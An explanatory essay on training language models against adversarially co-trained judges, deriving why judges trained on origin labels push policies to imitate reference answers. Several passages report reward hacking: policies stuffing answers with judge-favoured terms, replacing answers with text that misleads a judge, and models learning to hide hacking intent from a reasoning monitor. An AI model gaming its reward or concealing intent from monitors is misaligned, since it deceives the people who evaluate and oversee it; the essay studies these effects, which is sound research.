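# Why a judge trained to tell a model's answers from reference answers leads the model to imitate them

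## Value judges, reference answers and the hope of going beyond human quality

A language model can learn from the scores that a second model, the judge, gives its answers. In one family of methods, the judge keeps learning too. Its designers train it to tell the model's latest answers from a set of reference answers, usually written by people, while the model trains to score well with the judge. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that researchers train against each other, most famously to produce realistic images. A mathematical result from that work says that the training ends with the judge doing no better than chance and the model reproducing the distribution of the reference answers. That is a success if the goal is to imitate human writing faithfully, but it seems to limit the model to human quality. Whether it really does depends on what exactly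 the judge learns to detect.

### Policy, judge and reward

For each prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earned a reward. In its vocabulary the model is a policy, and π(y | x) stands for the probability that the policy gives to y. The judge turns a prompt and an answer into a number r(x, y). That number serves as the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise

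J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from π, and π₀ is the policy as it stood before this training began. The last term is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ, and β sets how much each unit of drift costs. With β at zero, only the score counts.

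Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built such a loop for open-ended requests, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Their policy produced eight answers to each request, and the judge scored each one from 0 to 9. The training algorithm then made answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. No person had to rate answers during training, which makes the method attractive but is also its weak point.

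### What goes wrong when the judge stays fixed

A frozen judge is one whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains on its scores. Its designers trained it on a finite set of rated answers, so it is roughly right about similar answers and unreliable about others. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether they deserve their scores or the judge is mistaken. After enough steps, the policy can concentrate on answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. The judge's accuracy on the original set gives little warning of this, because the mistakes that matter involve answers outside that set. Co-training is meant to reduce this problem by alternating between retraining the judge on the policy's current answers and training the policy on the new judge's scores.

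Even a mild optimizer can find such mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a prompt to raise the marks a judge gave the resulting explanations. The judge put heavy weight on certain standard terms, and the program arrived at a prompt that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The boilerplate raised the marks but added nothing to the content. The same paper shows that a judge's accuracy may not carry over beyond the examples used to tune it. A judging prompt that its developers had tuned to 80 percent agreement with human labels on 15 code directories agreed in only 51.9 percent of cases on the full set of 54 repositories.

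Liu and colleagues could follow the process more closely because they chose what "good" meant, using a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to stand in for the true standard. They collected its ratings of about 164,000 answers and trained smaller judges on them. One of these, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), matched the large model's ratings closely, at about 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Even so, most policies reached the small judges' top score of 9, while the large model's scores for the same policies eventually fell. Bigger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that the penalty fails because it adds up changes in probability regardless of their meaning. A policy can therefore pick up a small habit that raises its score a lot,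 such as a flattering tone, with very little penalty.

A more troubling result came from judges that write out their reasoning before they score. Policies trained with these judges also did well by the large model's standard. One of them, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90 percent of its comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as judge. But in the 100 or so examples that the researchers inspected, the policy had replaced the answer with text that misleads a judge. Agreement between two automatic judges is therefore weak evidence that a policy's answers are good, and a claim that a policy has beaten human writers needs stronger evidence.

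A policy does not always learn to exploit a flawed judge, though. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts an output as exploitation if the judge accepts it but the known correct answer shows it to be wrong. Against a deliberately flawed judge, exploitation set in at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 faulty samples. A policy that the researchers had not seeded with faulty answers produced only five in 76,800 samples and did not learn to exploit the flaw. A policy apparently has to find a loophole by chance often enough for the reward to reinforce it, so a frozen judge may work in a short run and fail in a long one.

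Retraining the judge creates its own problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a cycle of co-adaptation, in which every repair of the judge changes the policy's training environment and the policy adapts. As an example, the survey cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the models' written reasoning to the training signal, and the models learned to keep hacking without revealing their intent in that reasoning. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the same dynamic in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, where they train one policy to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model and an auditor to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. Any scheme that retrains its judge in this way keeps needing new labels, because each round produces answers that no one has seen before.

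### Origin labels and quality labels

Suppose a café owner is training a new taster on slices of cake. She could tell him whether each slice came from her grandmother's kitchen or from a factory, which is an origin label, or she could rate each slice out of ten wherever it came from, which is a quality label. As long as the grandmother's cakes are always better, both kinds of label teach him nearly the same thing. But if the factory starts making superb cakes, a taster trained on quality labels will give them ten, while one trained on origin labels will still mark them down for every sign of the factory that he can detect.

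For a language model, an origin label records whether an answer came from the reference set or from the policy, and a quality label records how good the answer is, whoever produced it. A judge trained only on origin labels is an origin judge, which much of the literature calls a discriminator or a critic. If the policy happens to write an answer that matches a reference word for word, any sensible quality label must be the same for both copies. Their origin labels still differ, and a judge that sees only the text cannot label both correctly. As the policy's answers come to match the references, the judge can learn less and less from origin labels, though it could still use quality labels to learn which answers are better.

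Origin labels are much easier to get than quality labels, which need a rater or a checking program for every new batch. Whoever runs the training already knows which answers came from the policy. Origin labels should also help against the cruder kinds of reward hacking. An answer stuffed with terms that a judge scores highly looks little like what people write, so an origin judge can learn to mark it down.

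People can easily mistake one kind for the other. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) separates value learning, which fits a reward function to human preferences, from imitation learning, which copies ideal behaviour. It counts as value learning the case where no one has rated anything and only the best action is recorded, so the reward model learns to rank that action above the alternatives. If the recorded action is a person's answer and the alternatives come from the policy, the label "better" carries the same information as an origin label. It is a correct quality label only while the human answer is better.

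Conversely, a judge trained on quality labels can learn to detect who wrote an answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a language model fine-tuned on experts' ratings of critiques. The judge improved mostly at identifying poor critiques, and models had often written these, so it might simply have learned to recognize a model's style. However, it kept its advantage over the untuned model when tested on rewritten critiques, so style can't be the whole explanation.

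A quality label can also be interpreted in different ways. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate answers: they may extend the designers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or exercise their own authority over what the system does. The hope of surpassing human quality fits best with the evidence model. If ratings are fallible evidence of what people would approve of, a judge trained on many ratings can become more accurate than any single one. This isn't possible if ratings are authoritative, because there is then no separate standard by which a rating could be wrong.

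### Recognising what one could not have written

A value judge is a model that scores answers by how far people would approve of them, in the more ambitious versions after reflection. The best reason to expect much of it is that people can often recognise a better answer than they can write. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrange tasks by difficulty along these lines. Some tasks a person can simply demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a system can learn them by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but not to assess. Hardly anyone could steer an oddly built robot through a backflip by hand, yet a viewer can tell whether it has done one. (For tasks whose results a person cannot judge unaided, they propose a debate between two models, with a human deciding who won.)

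Irving and colleagues compare the gap between demonstrating an answer and assessing one to the gap between P and NP in the theory of computation. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A sudoku, for example, may take an evening to fill in but only a minute to check. Supervised learning fits the answers H(q) that a human H gives to questions q, so it "cannot go beyond the training data", except by removing unsystematic errors. Reinforcement learning searches for an x that the human accepts when shown it, so that H(q, x) is true, and this x may be one that no human could have found. They offer this only as an analogy, since human judges are far less dependable than a checking program.

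A policy might exceed human quality even if its judge can only recognize good answers. Suppose the quality of human answers to a question follows a bell curve, and the policy starts as a perfect imitator of the people who wrote them. If a reliable judge picks the best of ten of the policy's answers, that answer will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the human mean, which is better than roughly 94 percent of human answers. With a hundred answers to choose from, the figure is about 2.5 standard deviations. If the policy then trains to produce what the judge picks and the cycle repeats, it may eventually surpass the best human answer in the set without anyone supplying a superhuman example. The judge must be reliable, because a larger set of answers also gives an unreliable judge more chances to pick one that fools it.

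The case is stronger if raters have time to reflect. A reader with a week, the relevant facts and a colleague to point out mistakes will approve of different, and presumably better, answers than a reader with thirty seconds. One could conceivably train a judge to predict the slower reader's verdict, using quick ratings of many answers, careful second looks at some of them and very thorough reviews of a few.

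The gap between recognising good work and producing it varies by subject. A contributor to the discussion around *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* wonders whether people like John von Neumann and Terence Tao went into mathematics because checking work there is definitely easier than producing it, whereas in philosophy or long-range strategy other people find it hard to tell good work from bad. If so, this is a particular problem for a judge of values, because questions about what people ought to approve of are much closer to philosophy than to mathematics.

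### An ideal that no one can sample from

The goal of satisfying people's considered wishes is older than language models. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. The man's volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's volition, which is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity: specifying values by describing a procedure for finding them rather than listing them. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave what was, to his knowledge, the first precise version that would not obviously end terribly if pursued, though he did not think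 it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

A definition of this kind yields no examples. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes Christiano's procedure, which takes a mathematical model of one human brain, gives it an environment in which to reflect on the good for centuries, and adopts whatever measure of value it produces. This defines an answer but gives little help in finding it, much as the phrase "the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰" defines a number without helping anyone calculate it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people's volition can't be read directly, and that extrapolating it might give unpredictable or contradictory results. *On the limits of idealized values* goes further and gives reasons, including circularity and indeterminacy, to doubt that an idealized self can provide the authoritative standard people want, so there may be no single set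 of ideal answers to approximate.

Language models have brought the idea back in a more modest form, in which a model predicts what people would approve of and its prediction serves as the reward. *Consent Based RL*, a related proposal, uses a saved copy of the model from before training as the judge. The copy approves or rejects each attempt before the model learns from it. It never changes, which is meant to protect against drifting values, but a frozen judge is open to the kind of exploitation that Liu and colleagues measured. Because the approval is the model's own, the scheme also assumes that the model was already close to what people want when the copy was made.

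Suppose the builders of a value judge want to protect it from exploitation by co-training it with the free origin labels. They need reference answers to compare with the policy's. Ideally these would be the answers people would give after all that reflection, but no one can sample those. The builders have only the answers that people actually wrote, often in a hurry and with the usual gaps in their knowledge. The asymmetry that Irving and colleagues describe, which supported the hope of going beyond human quality, becomes a problem here. If people can recognise better answers than they can write, then their written answers are worse than the ones they would approve of, and a judge that marks answers down for differing from the written ones will penalise improvements as well as tricks. Quality labels avoid this problem, since a person can rate an answer that no person could have written. But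 they cost more, and the policy again trains against a fixed judge between rounds of rating.

Can a value judge trained against a policy, with human answers as its references, make the policy's answers better than the human ones? Some people say it doesn't need to, because matching what people would do is the right goal. Others blame the labels and want the judge to learn quality from ratings or checks that ignore who wrote each answer. A third option is to keep the adversarial training but change the data, either by using references better than ordinary human writing or by adding counterexamples that teach the judge which human answers are bad.

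## The proof that the judge ends up guessing and the policy ends up at the reference

The proof that the judge ends up guessing and the policy ends up matching the reference takes about half a page. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) gave it for the image-generating networks the paper introduced. The paper compares the network that produces images to counterfeiters and the network that inspects them to the police, and shows that, under ideal conditions, the police end up unable to tell counterfeit banknotes from real ones. The proof needs only two probability distributions over the same set of things, so it also applies to a language model's answers.

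### Four possible answers to one prompt

For a single prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability that a reference answer is y and π(y) the probability that the policy answers y. Suppose only four answers are possible, with quality 0, 1, 2 and 3. People write the first three with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The fourth is better than anything a person has written, so its reference probability is 0. The policy begins with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, so it sometimes gives the superhuman answer, but its mean quality is only 0.65, compared with 1.0 for the references.

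The judge receives one answer at a time, from the references half the time and from the policy the other half. It outputs D(y), its estimate of the probability that y is a reference answer. Its training pushes up

V(D, π) = Σ ρ(y) log D(y) + Σ π(y) log(1 − D(y)),

where each sum runs over all answers and log is the natural logarithm. This is a cross-entropy objective, the usual one for training a classifier. The first sum is high when the judge gives reference answers a D close to 1, and the second is high when it gives the policy's answers a D close to 0. Confident mistakes cost a great deal, because a logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero. A judge that always outputs 1/2 gets log 1/2 + log 1/2, which is −log 4, or about −1.386. The policy trains in the opposite direction, to make V as small as it can.

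### The best possible judge

An ideal judge can choose its output for each answer separately, so the best judge is the one that maximises V answer by answer. An answer y contributes ρ(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y)). Raising D(y) slightly increases the first part at the rate ρ(y)/D(y) and decreases the second at the rate π(y)/(1 − D(y)). The best output is the one at which the two rates are equal:

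D*(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y)).

Out of all the times the judge sees y, this is the fraction in which y came from the references. The values for the four answers are below.

| Quality of the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability ρ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Starting policy π | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best judge's score D* | 0.286 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

A judge that used these scores to guess where each answer came from would be right 67.5 percent of the time.

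Across the answers that people write, the score rises with quality, but only because this policy writes the bad ones too often and the good ones too rarely compared with the references. The formula for the score doesn't include quality. Someone who tested the judge only on human answers would find that it ranked them perfectly, and might wrongly conclude that it had learned what a good answer is. Suppose the policy had started with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.3, for a mean quality of 1.95. The references would be the same, but the best judge would score the four answers 0.8, 0.706, 0.333 and 0, ranking the worst answer highest.

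### What the policy minimises

Now suppose that the policy always faces the best judge. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (ρ + π)/2. Then D* is ρ/2m and 1 − D* is π/2m. Substituting these into V splits a −log 2 off each sum and leaves two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

V(D*, π) = −log 4 + KL(ρ ‖ m) + KL(π ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(ρ, π).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two KL terms. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), it lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.693. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2 when they have no answer in common. A guessing judge gets −log 4, so the rest of the formula measures how much better than guessing the best judge can do. In the example, the divergence is 0.085 and V is −1.217.

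The policy can't change the −log 4 term, so it minimizes the divergence, which reaches zero only when π = ρ. D* is then ρ/(ρ + ρ), or 1/2, for every answer that people write. When the policy is halfway between its start and the references, the scores are 0.364, 0.545, 0.615 and 0. The scores of the human answers get closer together as the policy approaches the references, and they are equal once it matches them.

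This identifies the minimum but doesn't show that training reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small enough downhill steps lead to π = ρ, provided that the judge returns to its optimum after each one. For any fixed judge, V changes in a straight line as probability moves from one answer to another. The value against the best judge is the highest of these lines at each point, so it is bowl-shaped and has no local minimum above the true one. In practice, the researchers updated the judge only once for each update of the generator.

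If the judge in the example stayed frozen at its initial scores while the policy trained, the policy would do best by always giving the quality-2 answer, which scores 0.8. V would fall from −1.217 to −2.211, which would look like an improvement, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise from 0.085 to 0.423. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that, in general, training the policy against a judge that is not optimal only lowers a lower bound on the divergence, which does not guarantee that the divergence itself goes down.

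The policy's mean quality in this case would be 2.0, twice the human average, but only by luck. A frozen judge from the alternative start would have driven the policy to the worst answer instead. The gain would also disappear once the judge was retrained against a policy that always gives the quality-2 answer. The judge's score for that answer would drop to 0.167, and the two worse human answers, which the policy had stopped writing, would score 1. Co-training therefore pulls the policy back from overshooting in either direction.

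### Other rewards, same resting point

Designers rarely use the original reward unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to raise log D rather than to lower log(1 − D), which gives it a stronger signal early on without changing the resting point. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that against the best judge, each update of this version descends the gradient of KL(π ‖ ρ) − 2 · JSD(ρ, π). They found the minus sign troubling because the second term, on its own, pushes the distributions apart. But the two terms add up to 2 · KL(m ‖ ρ), which is zero only when the policy equals the reference.

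*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) does a similar calculation for language models. The policy receives a verifiable reward multiplied by a function of the judge's output, and the paper derives the divergence that corresponds to each of four functions. The table applies these formulas to the starting policy.

| Reward | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Divergence |
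|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −0.92 | 0.41 | 1.39 | −∞ | Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ ρ) |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.34 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0 | One-sided Jensen–Shannon, KL(π ‖ m) |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.63 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 0 | Squared Hellinger |
| D | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | Vincze–Le Cam |

Damani and colleagues chose the plain D because it stays between 0 and 1, so no single answer can dominate an update. The choice affects the course of training and how heavily the superhuman answer is penalized. With the log-odds in the first row, a single superhuman answer gets an unlimited penalty, while with D it gets a reward of zero. The optimum is the same in every case, because all four divergences are zero only at π = ρ.

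The same holds for any reward that rises with D. The policy has nothing to gain from changing only if all the answers it gives earn the same reward and no other answer would earn more. It must therefore give every answer that humans give, because any it left out would score 1, more than the answers it does give. It also can't give answers that humans never give, since those would score 0, below the human ones. For the answers that both give, equal rewards mean an equal ratio of ρ to π, and since both sets of probabilities add up to one, that ratio must be 1.

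Changing the judge's objective doesn't help either. *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (2019) lists what the judge estimates in several variants: a least-squares loss gives the Pearson χ² divergence, a hinge loss gives the reverse KL, and Wasserstein GANs estimate how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. These quantities weight small and large differences differently, but none of them favours a policy that is better than its references.

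### A judge that compares pairs

Some recent systems show the judge two answers at once. The design comes from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which gives each image a raw score s and estimates the probability that a real image is more realistic than a generated one as σ(s(real) − s(generated)). Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as references and training smaller models to get high raw scores.

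Reward models are usually trained on human preferences with this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Chi and colleagues always label the GPT-5-Chat answer the winner instead of asking people to choose, so the judge still learns from origin labels.

The best pairwise judge relies on the same ratio, ρ/π, as the best single-answer judge. Suppose the judge is given two answers, y and y′, one from the reference and one from the policy. The odds that y is the reference are ρ(y)π(y′) to ρ(y′)π(y). If the judge scores each answer by log(ρ/π), the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of these odds, so the judge gets the right probability for every pair. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that this score is optimal, up to a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. They assume a finite set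 of answers, positive probabilities throughout and no restriction on the judge.

In the example, the three human answers score −0.92, 0.41 and 1.39, as the first row of the table above shows. Given an answer of quality 2 and one of quality 0, the judge would give ten-to-one odds that the better one is the reference. The superhuman answer breaks the assumption that all probabilities are positive, so the judge's best score for it has no lower limit. Even if one person in a million wrote it, it would score about −10.8. The policy's average reward is −KL(π ‖ ρ) plus the constant, so it is again highest at π = ρ, where all the scores are equal.

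*On Relativistic f-Divergences* proves more generally that pairwise objectives of this type are divergences. The result also covers a variant that compares each item's score with the other group's average. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this variant to a language model's internal activity rather than its text.

Ideal judges of the two kinds would thus carry the same information, but real ones do not always work equally well. When Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o gave it a score of 48.9 after training with the pairwise judge and 47.9 after training with a cross-entropy judge. The gap presumably comes from how imperfect judges learn or from the scale of their rewards, since the theory predicts no difference between ideal judges.

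### The policy's average ends at the references' average

If π equals ρ, then for any function q that assigns a quality to each answer,

Σ π(y) q(y) = Σ ρ(y) q(y).

It doesn't matter whether q is a hurried reader's verdict, the result of a unit test or the approval people would give after long reflection. The policy's average q equals the references' average because the policy gives each answer as often as the references do. In the example, mean quality rises from 0.65 to 1.0 and stops there.

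This rules out new kinds of answer, and it also rules out favouring the better answers that people already write. A policy that always gave the quality-2 answer would average twice the quality of human answers, but the judge would push it away from doing so because people give that answer only one time in five. At equilibrium the policy also gives the worst human answer one time in five, as people do.

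The equality also means that a policy that starts out better than its references gets worse. The one with a mean quality of 1.95 would fall to 1.0, losing almost half its quality in training that its designers may have intended to improve it. Someone could still draw ten answers from the finished policy and keep the best, but they would need a judge of quality to choose it.

### An answer that no person would write scores zero

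Even long before equilibrium, if ρ(y) is zero, D*(y) is zero whenever the policy gives y at all, be it once in a million times. In the example, the superhuman answer therefore scores 0 against the starting policy, the better alternative and every policy between the start and the references.

An answer better than any person could write scores zero, because the judge can identify it with certainty as the policy's. A page of gibberish would also score zero, since people don't write that either. The formula can't tell whether people don't write an answer because it is beyond them or because it is worthless.

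The starting policy's answers score 0.423 on average, so the first policy update favours answers of quality 1 and 2, which score above that, and suppresses those of quality 0 and 3. The mean quality can rise even as the best answer disappears, so someone who watched only the mean would not notice the loss.

If people do write such an answer occasionally, the judge penalizes it only when the policy writes it more often than they do. Suppose that one reference in a thousand has quality 3. At the policy's initial rate of one in twenty, the answer scores about 0.02. The score rises as the policy's rate falls, reaching 1/2 at one in a thousand and exceeding 1/2 below that rate.

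At equilibrium, neither the references nor the policy supplies the superhuman answer. The proof doesn't determine the judge's score for it because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the judge needn't be defined for things that neither side produces. For this to be a true equilibrium, though, the score must be no higher than 1/2, or the policy would gain by giving the answer again. A real judge might well score it higher, because it generalises from other good answers. The policy would then start to produce the answer, the next round of training would label those answers as the policy's, and the score would fall. A superhuman answer could therefore appear occasionally during training without ever becoming established.

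### What the proof assumes

Each of these assumptions does a specific job.

- The judge is unlimited. This allows the proof to choose D separately for each answer, or "in function space", as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) puts it. A real judge has one set of weights for all answers, so it may miss some differences between the two distributions, and the policy is under no pressure to remove a difference that the judge can't detect.
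- The data are unlimited. The sums in V are exact averages over ρ and π, while designers have only samples. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) describes much of the field as working on the finite-sample version of the problem of minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For language models the samples are very thin. Damani and colleagues have one human answer per prompt, and an unlimited judge could simply memorise it, in which case the policy could match the references only by reciting them.
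- Training converges. The bowl-shaped surface guarantees this if the policy can adjust its probabilities directly and the judge is optimal after every step. A neural network adjusts weights instead, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this creates additional points at which training can settle and removes the theoretical guarantee.
- The labels record origin. This is where ρ and π enter the judge's objective. If the labels recorded whether a rater approved of an answer, the best output for each answer would be the share of raters who approve of it, and how often people or the policy wrote it would drop out of the formula.
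- The references stay fixed. The policy approaches ρ, whatever ρ happens to be, so the limit is human only if the references are. If someone replaced them during training, the minimum would move with them.
- The negatives, meaning the answers labelled as not from the references, all come from the current policy. This makes D* equal to 1/2 exactly where the policy matches the references. Ma and colleagues show that mixing in answers from earlier policies changes the reward.
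- There is no KL penalty. With β above zero, the policy would also be drawn towards its starting distribution, and the minimum would be a compromise between the two.

The penalty on superhuman answers depends on fewer of these assumptions than the limit on average quality does. It applies to an answer if the judge is trained on origin labels, the references don't contain that answer, and the judge can recognise it as one that people don't write. Training doesn't have to converge, and the policy doesn't have to be close to the references.

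### When the judge is too strong too early

The policy can also stop learning if the judge separates its answers from the references perfectly. Every answer from the policy then scores close to 0, so the rewards are flat, just as they are at equilibrium, where the judge can't tell the two sources apart and every answer scores 1/2. Someone who looked only at the rewards might confuse this case with equilibrium, even though the policy may be far from matching the references. The judge's accuracy distinguishes the two cases, since it is 50 percent at equilibrium and close to 100 percent when the judge separates the sources perfectly.

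Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the second case arises easily with images. A network that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture can produce only a thin slice of all possible pictures, and real photographs seem to occupy another thin slice. Two such slices hardly ever coincide over any stretch, so a perfect judge almost always exists. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays at its maximum, log 2, however close the slices are, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

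They tested this by training an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, then freezing it and training a new judge from scratch. The judge reached full accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained longest, whose pictures were already remarkably good. As the judge improved, the learning signal it passed back to the generator shrank, by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps.

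The log D reward is meant to prevent this. When D rises from 0.001 to 0.01, log(1 − D) changes by only 0.009, while log D changes by 2.3. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that with this reward the updates became large and erratic as the judge approached perfection, which lowered the quality of the pictures. One of their remedies is to add random noise to both real and generated pictures, so that the two distributions overlap and the judge can't separate them perfectly.

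A language model is somewhat different because it learns from the scores themselves, not from a signal passed back through the judge. It needs its answers to differ in score, so it has little to learn from if all eight answers to a prompt score almost exactly 0. Many systems, including that of Ma and colleagues, also divide the differences by their spread within the group, which could magnify meaningless variation into a full-sized update. Jiang and colleagues add that a judge whose references come from a much stronger model tends to pick up superficial differences in style and then saturate quickly, so they take their references from the policy's own starting model.

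Researchers have found practical ways to keep the judge from telling the policy's answers and the reference answers apart too easily. Chi and colleagues first train the policy to imitate the reference answers directly, while the judge trains on the same data. Without this warm-up for the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.7 instead of 50.8. They attribute the drop to the judge distinguishing the two sources too easily at the start. Damani and colleagues update their judge only when its accuracy on the policy's latest answers drops below 80 percent.

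## The same result in imitation learning, and what reward remains

The GAN proof concerns single items, such as one picture or one answer. A robot learning to walk has a harder task, because each movement changes the position from which it makes the next. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the result to this kind of behaviour. Its method, GAIL, has the same end point, where the learner does what its examples do, as often as they do it, and the judge can only guess which is which.

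### Matching behaviour over many steps

In imitation learning, a policy learns from demonstrations by an expert, either a person or another program. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met. Supervised fine-tuning applies this method to text by training a language model to predict reference answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A driving policy trained by behavioural cloning may drift towards the kerb, where the expert never went. It then has no example of how to steer back, so its mistakes compound.

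Inverse reinforcement learning first searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best possible, then trains a policy on that reward. Mistakes don't compound in the same way, because the reward covers whole sequences of actions. But many of these methods had to run reinforcement learning again for every change to the reward function.

Ho and Ermon avoid this expense by comparing the learner's behaviour with the expert's directly. They use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy π visits each state s and takes each action a there:

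d_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

The sum is over time steps t, and P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability of being in state s at step t under policy π. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. If a robot reaches a doorway at steps 0 and 2 and turns left both times, and γ is 0.9, the pair "doorway, turn left" gets 1 + 0.9² = 1.81.

A policy's expected total reward under a reward function r is the sum of d_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, where d_π is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward under every reward function. This is the many-step version of the rule that a policy matching the references has the same average quality as they do.

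GAIL's judge sees one state and action at a time and estimates whether the expert or the learner produced them. If D stands for the probability that it was the expert (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention), the best judge is

D*(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a)),

where d_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The formula is the one for single answers with occupancy in place of probability, and substituting it into the judge's objective again produces a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The learner minimises

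D_JS(d_π, d_E) − λ · H(π),

up to a constant. H is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how much randomness is worth. With λ at zero, the only minimum is the expert's own behaviour, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. With λ above zero, the learner ends up somewhat more random than the expert. Ho and Ermon left the entropy term out of all their experiments except one, a task called Reacher, where a λ of 0.001 helped slightly.

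The learner can't choose its occupancy measure freely, since a robot can't be in the kitchen without first crossing the hall. But any mixture of two possible measures is also possible, so the possible measures form a convex set, and the loss over that set is still bowl-shaped.

Ho and Ermon reached this game from inverse reinforcement learning. They asked what policy results from finding the expert's reward function, with some penalty on complicated ones, and then optimising it. They proved that the policy's occupancy measure comes as close as possible to the expert's, where the penalty determines how closeness is measured. Without a penalty, the two match exactly. The procedure selects a reward function for which the expert is already optimal, so optimising that function does not lead beyond the expert.

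Experiments are consistent with the theory. On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave GAIL 50 demonstrations per task. It scored 140.2 on a swimming task, where the expert scored 141.1, and 1,642.8 on a running task, where the expert scored 1,811.2. These experiments are weak tests of whether imitation limits a model to the expert's level, because the experts in both studies were programs trained on the true reward, which left little room to outperform them.

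### A whole answer as one action

For a language model, the simplest choice is to treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action. The occupancy of a prompt and answer is then the prompt's frequency times π(y | x). The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so matching occupancy means matching the reference distribution of answers for every prompt, and GAIL's result reduces to the GAN result.

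The result is the same if we treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Each stretch of text can arise in only one way, so equal occupancies imply equal probabilities for every complete answer. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) shows something similar for environments that respond at random. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities are the same for expert and learner, so they cancel in the judge's formula.

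Treating the answer as one action also settles a dispute about AIRL, the adversarial inverse reinforcement learning method of Fu and colleagues. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) concludes that AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence between occupancy measures, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also pairs AIRL with the reverse KL. *f-IRL* (2020) argues against this because AIRL's judge contains the policy's probability of an action in a given state, not its occupancy. This difference matters only if the expert and the learner visit states at different rates. When the states are prompts that arrive from outside, both visit them at the same rates, so the reverse KL reading is correct.

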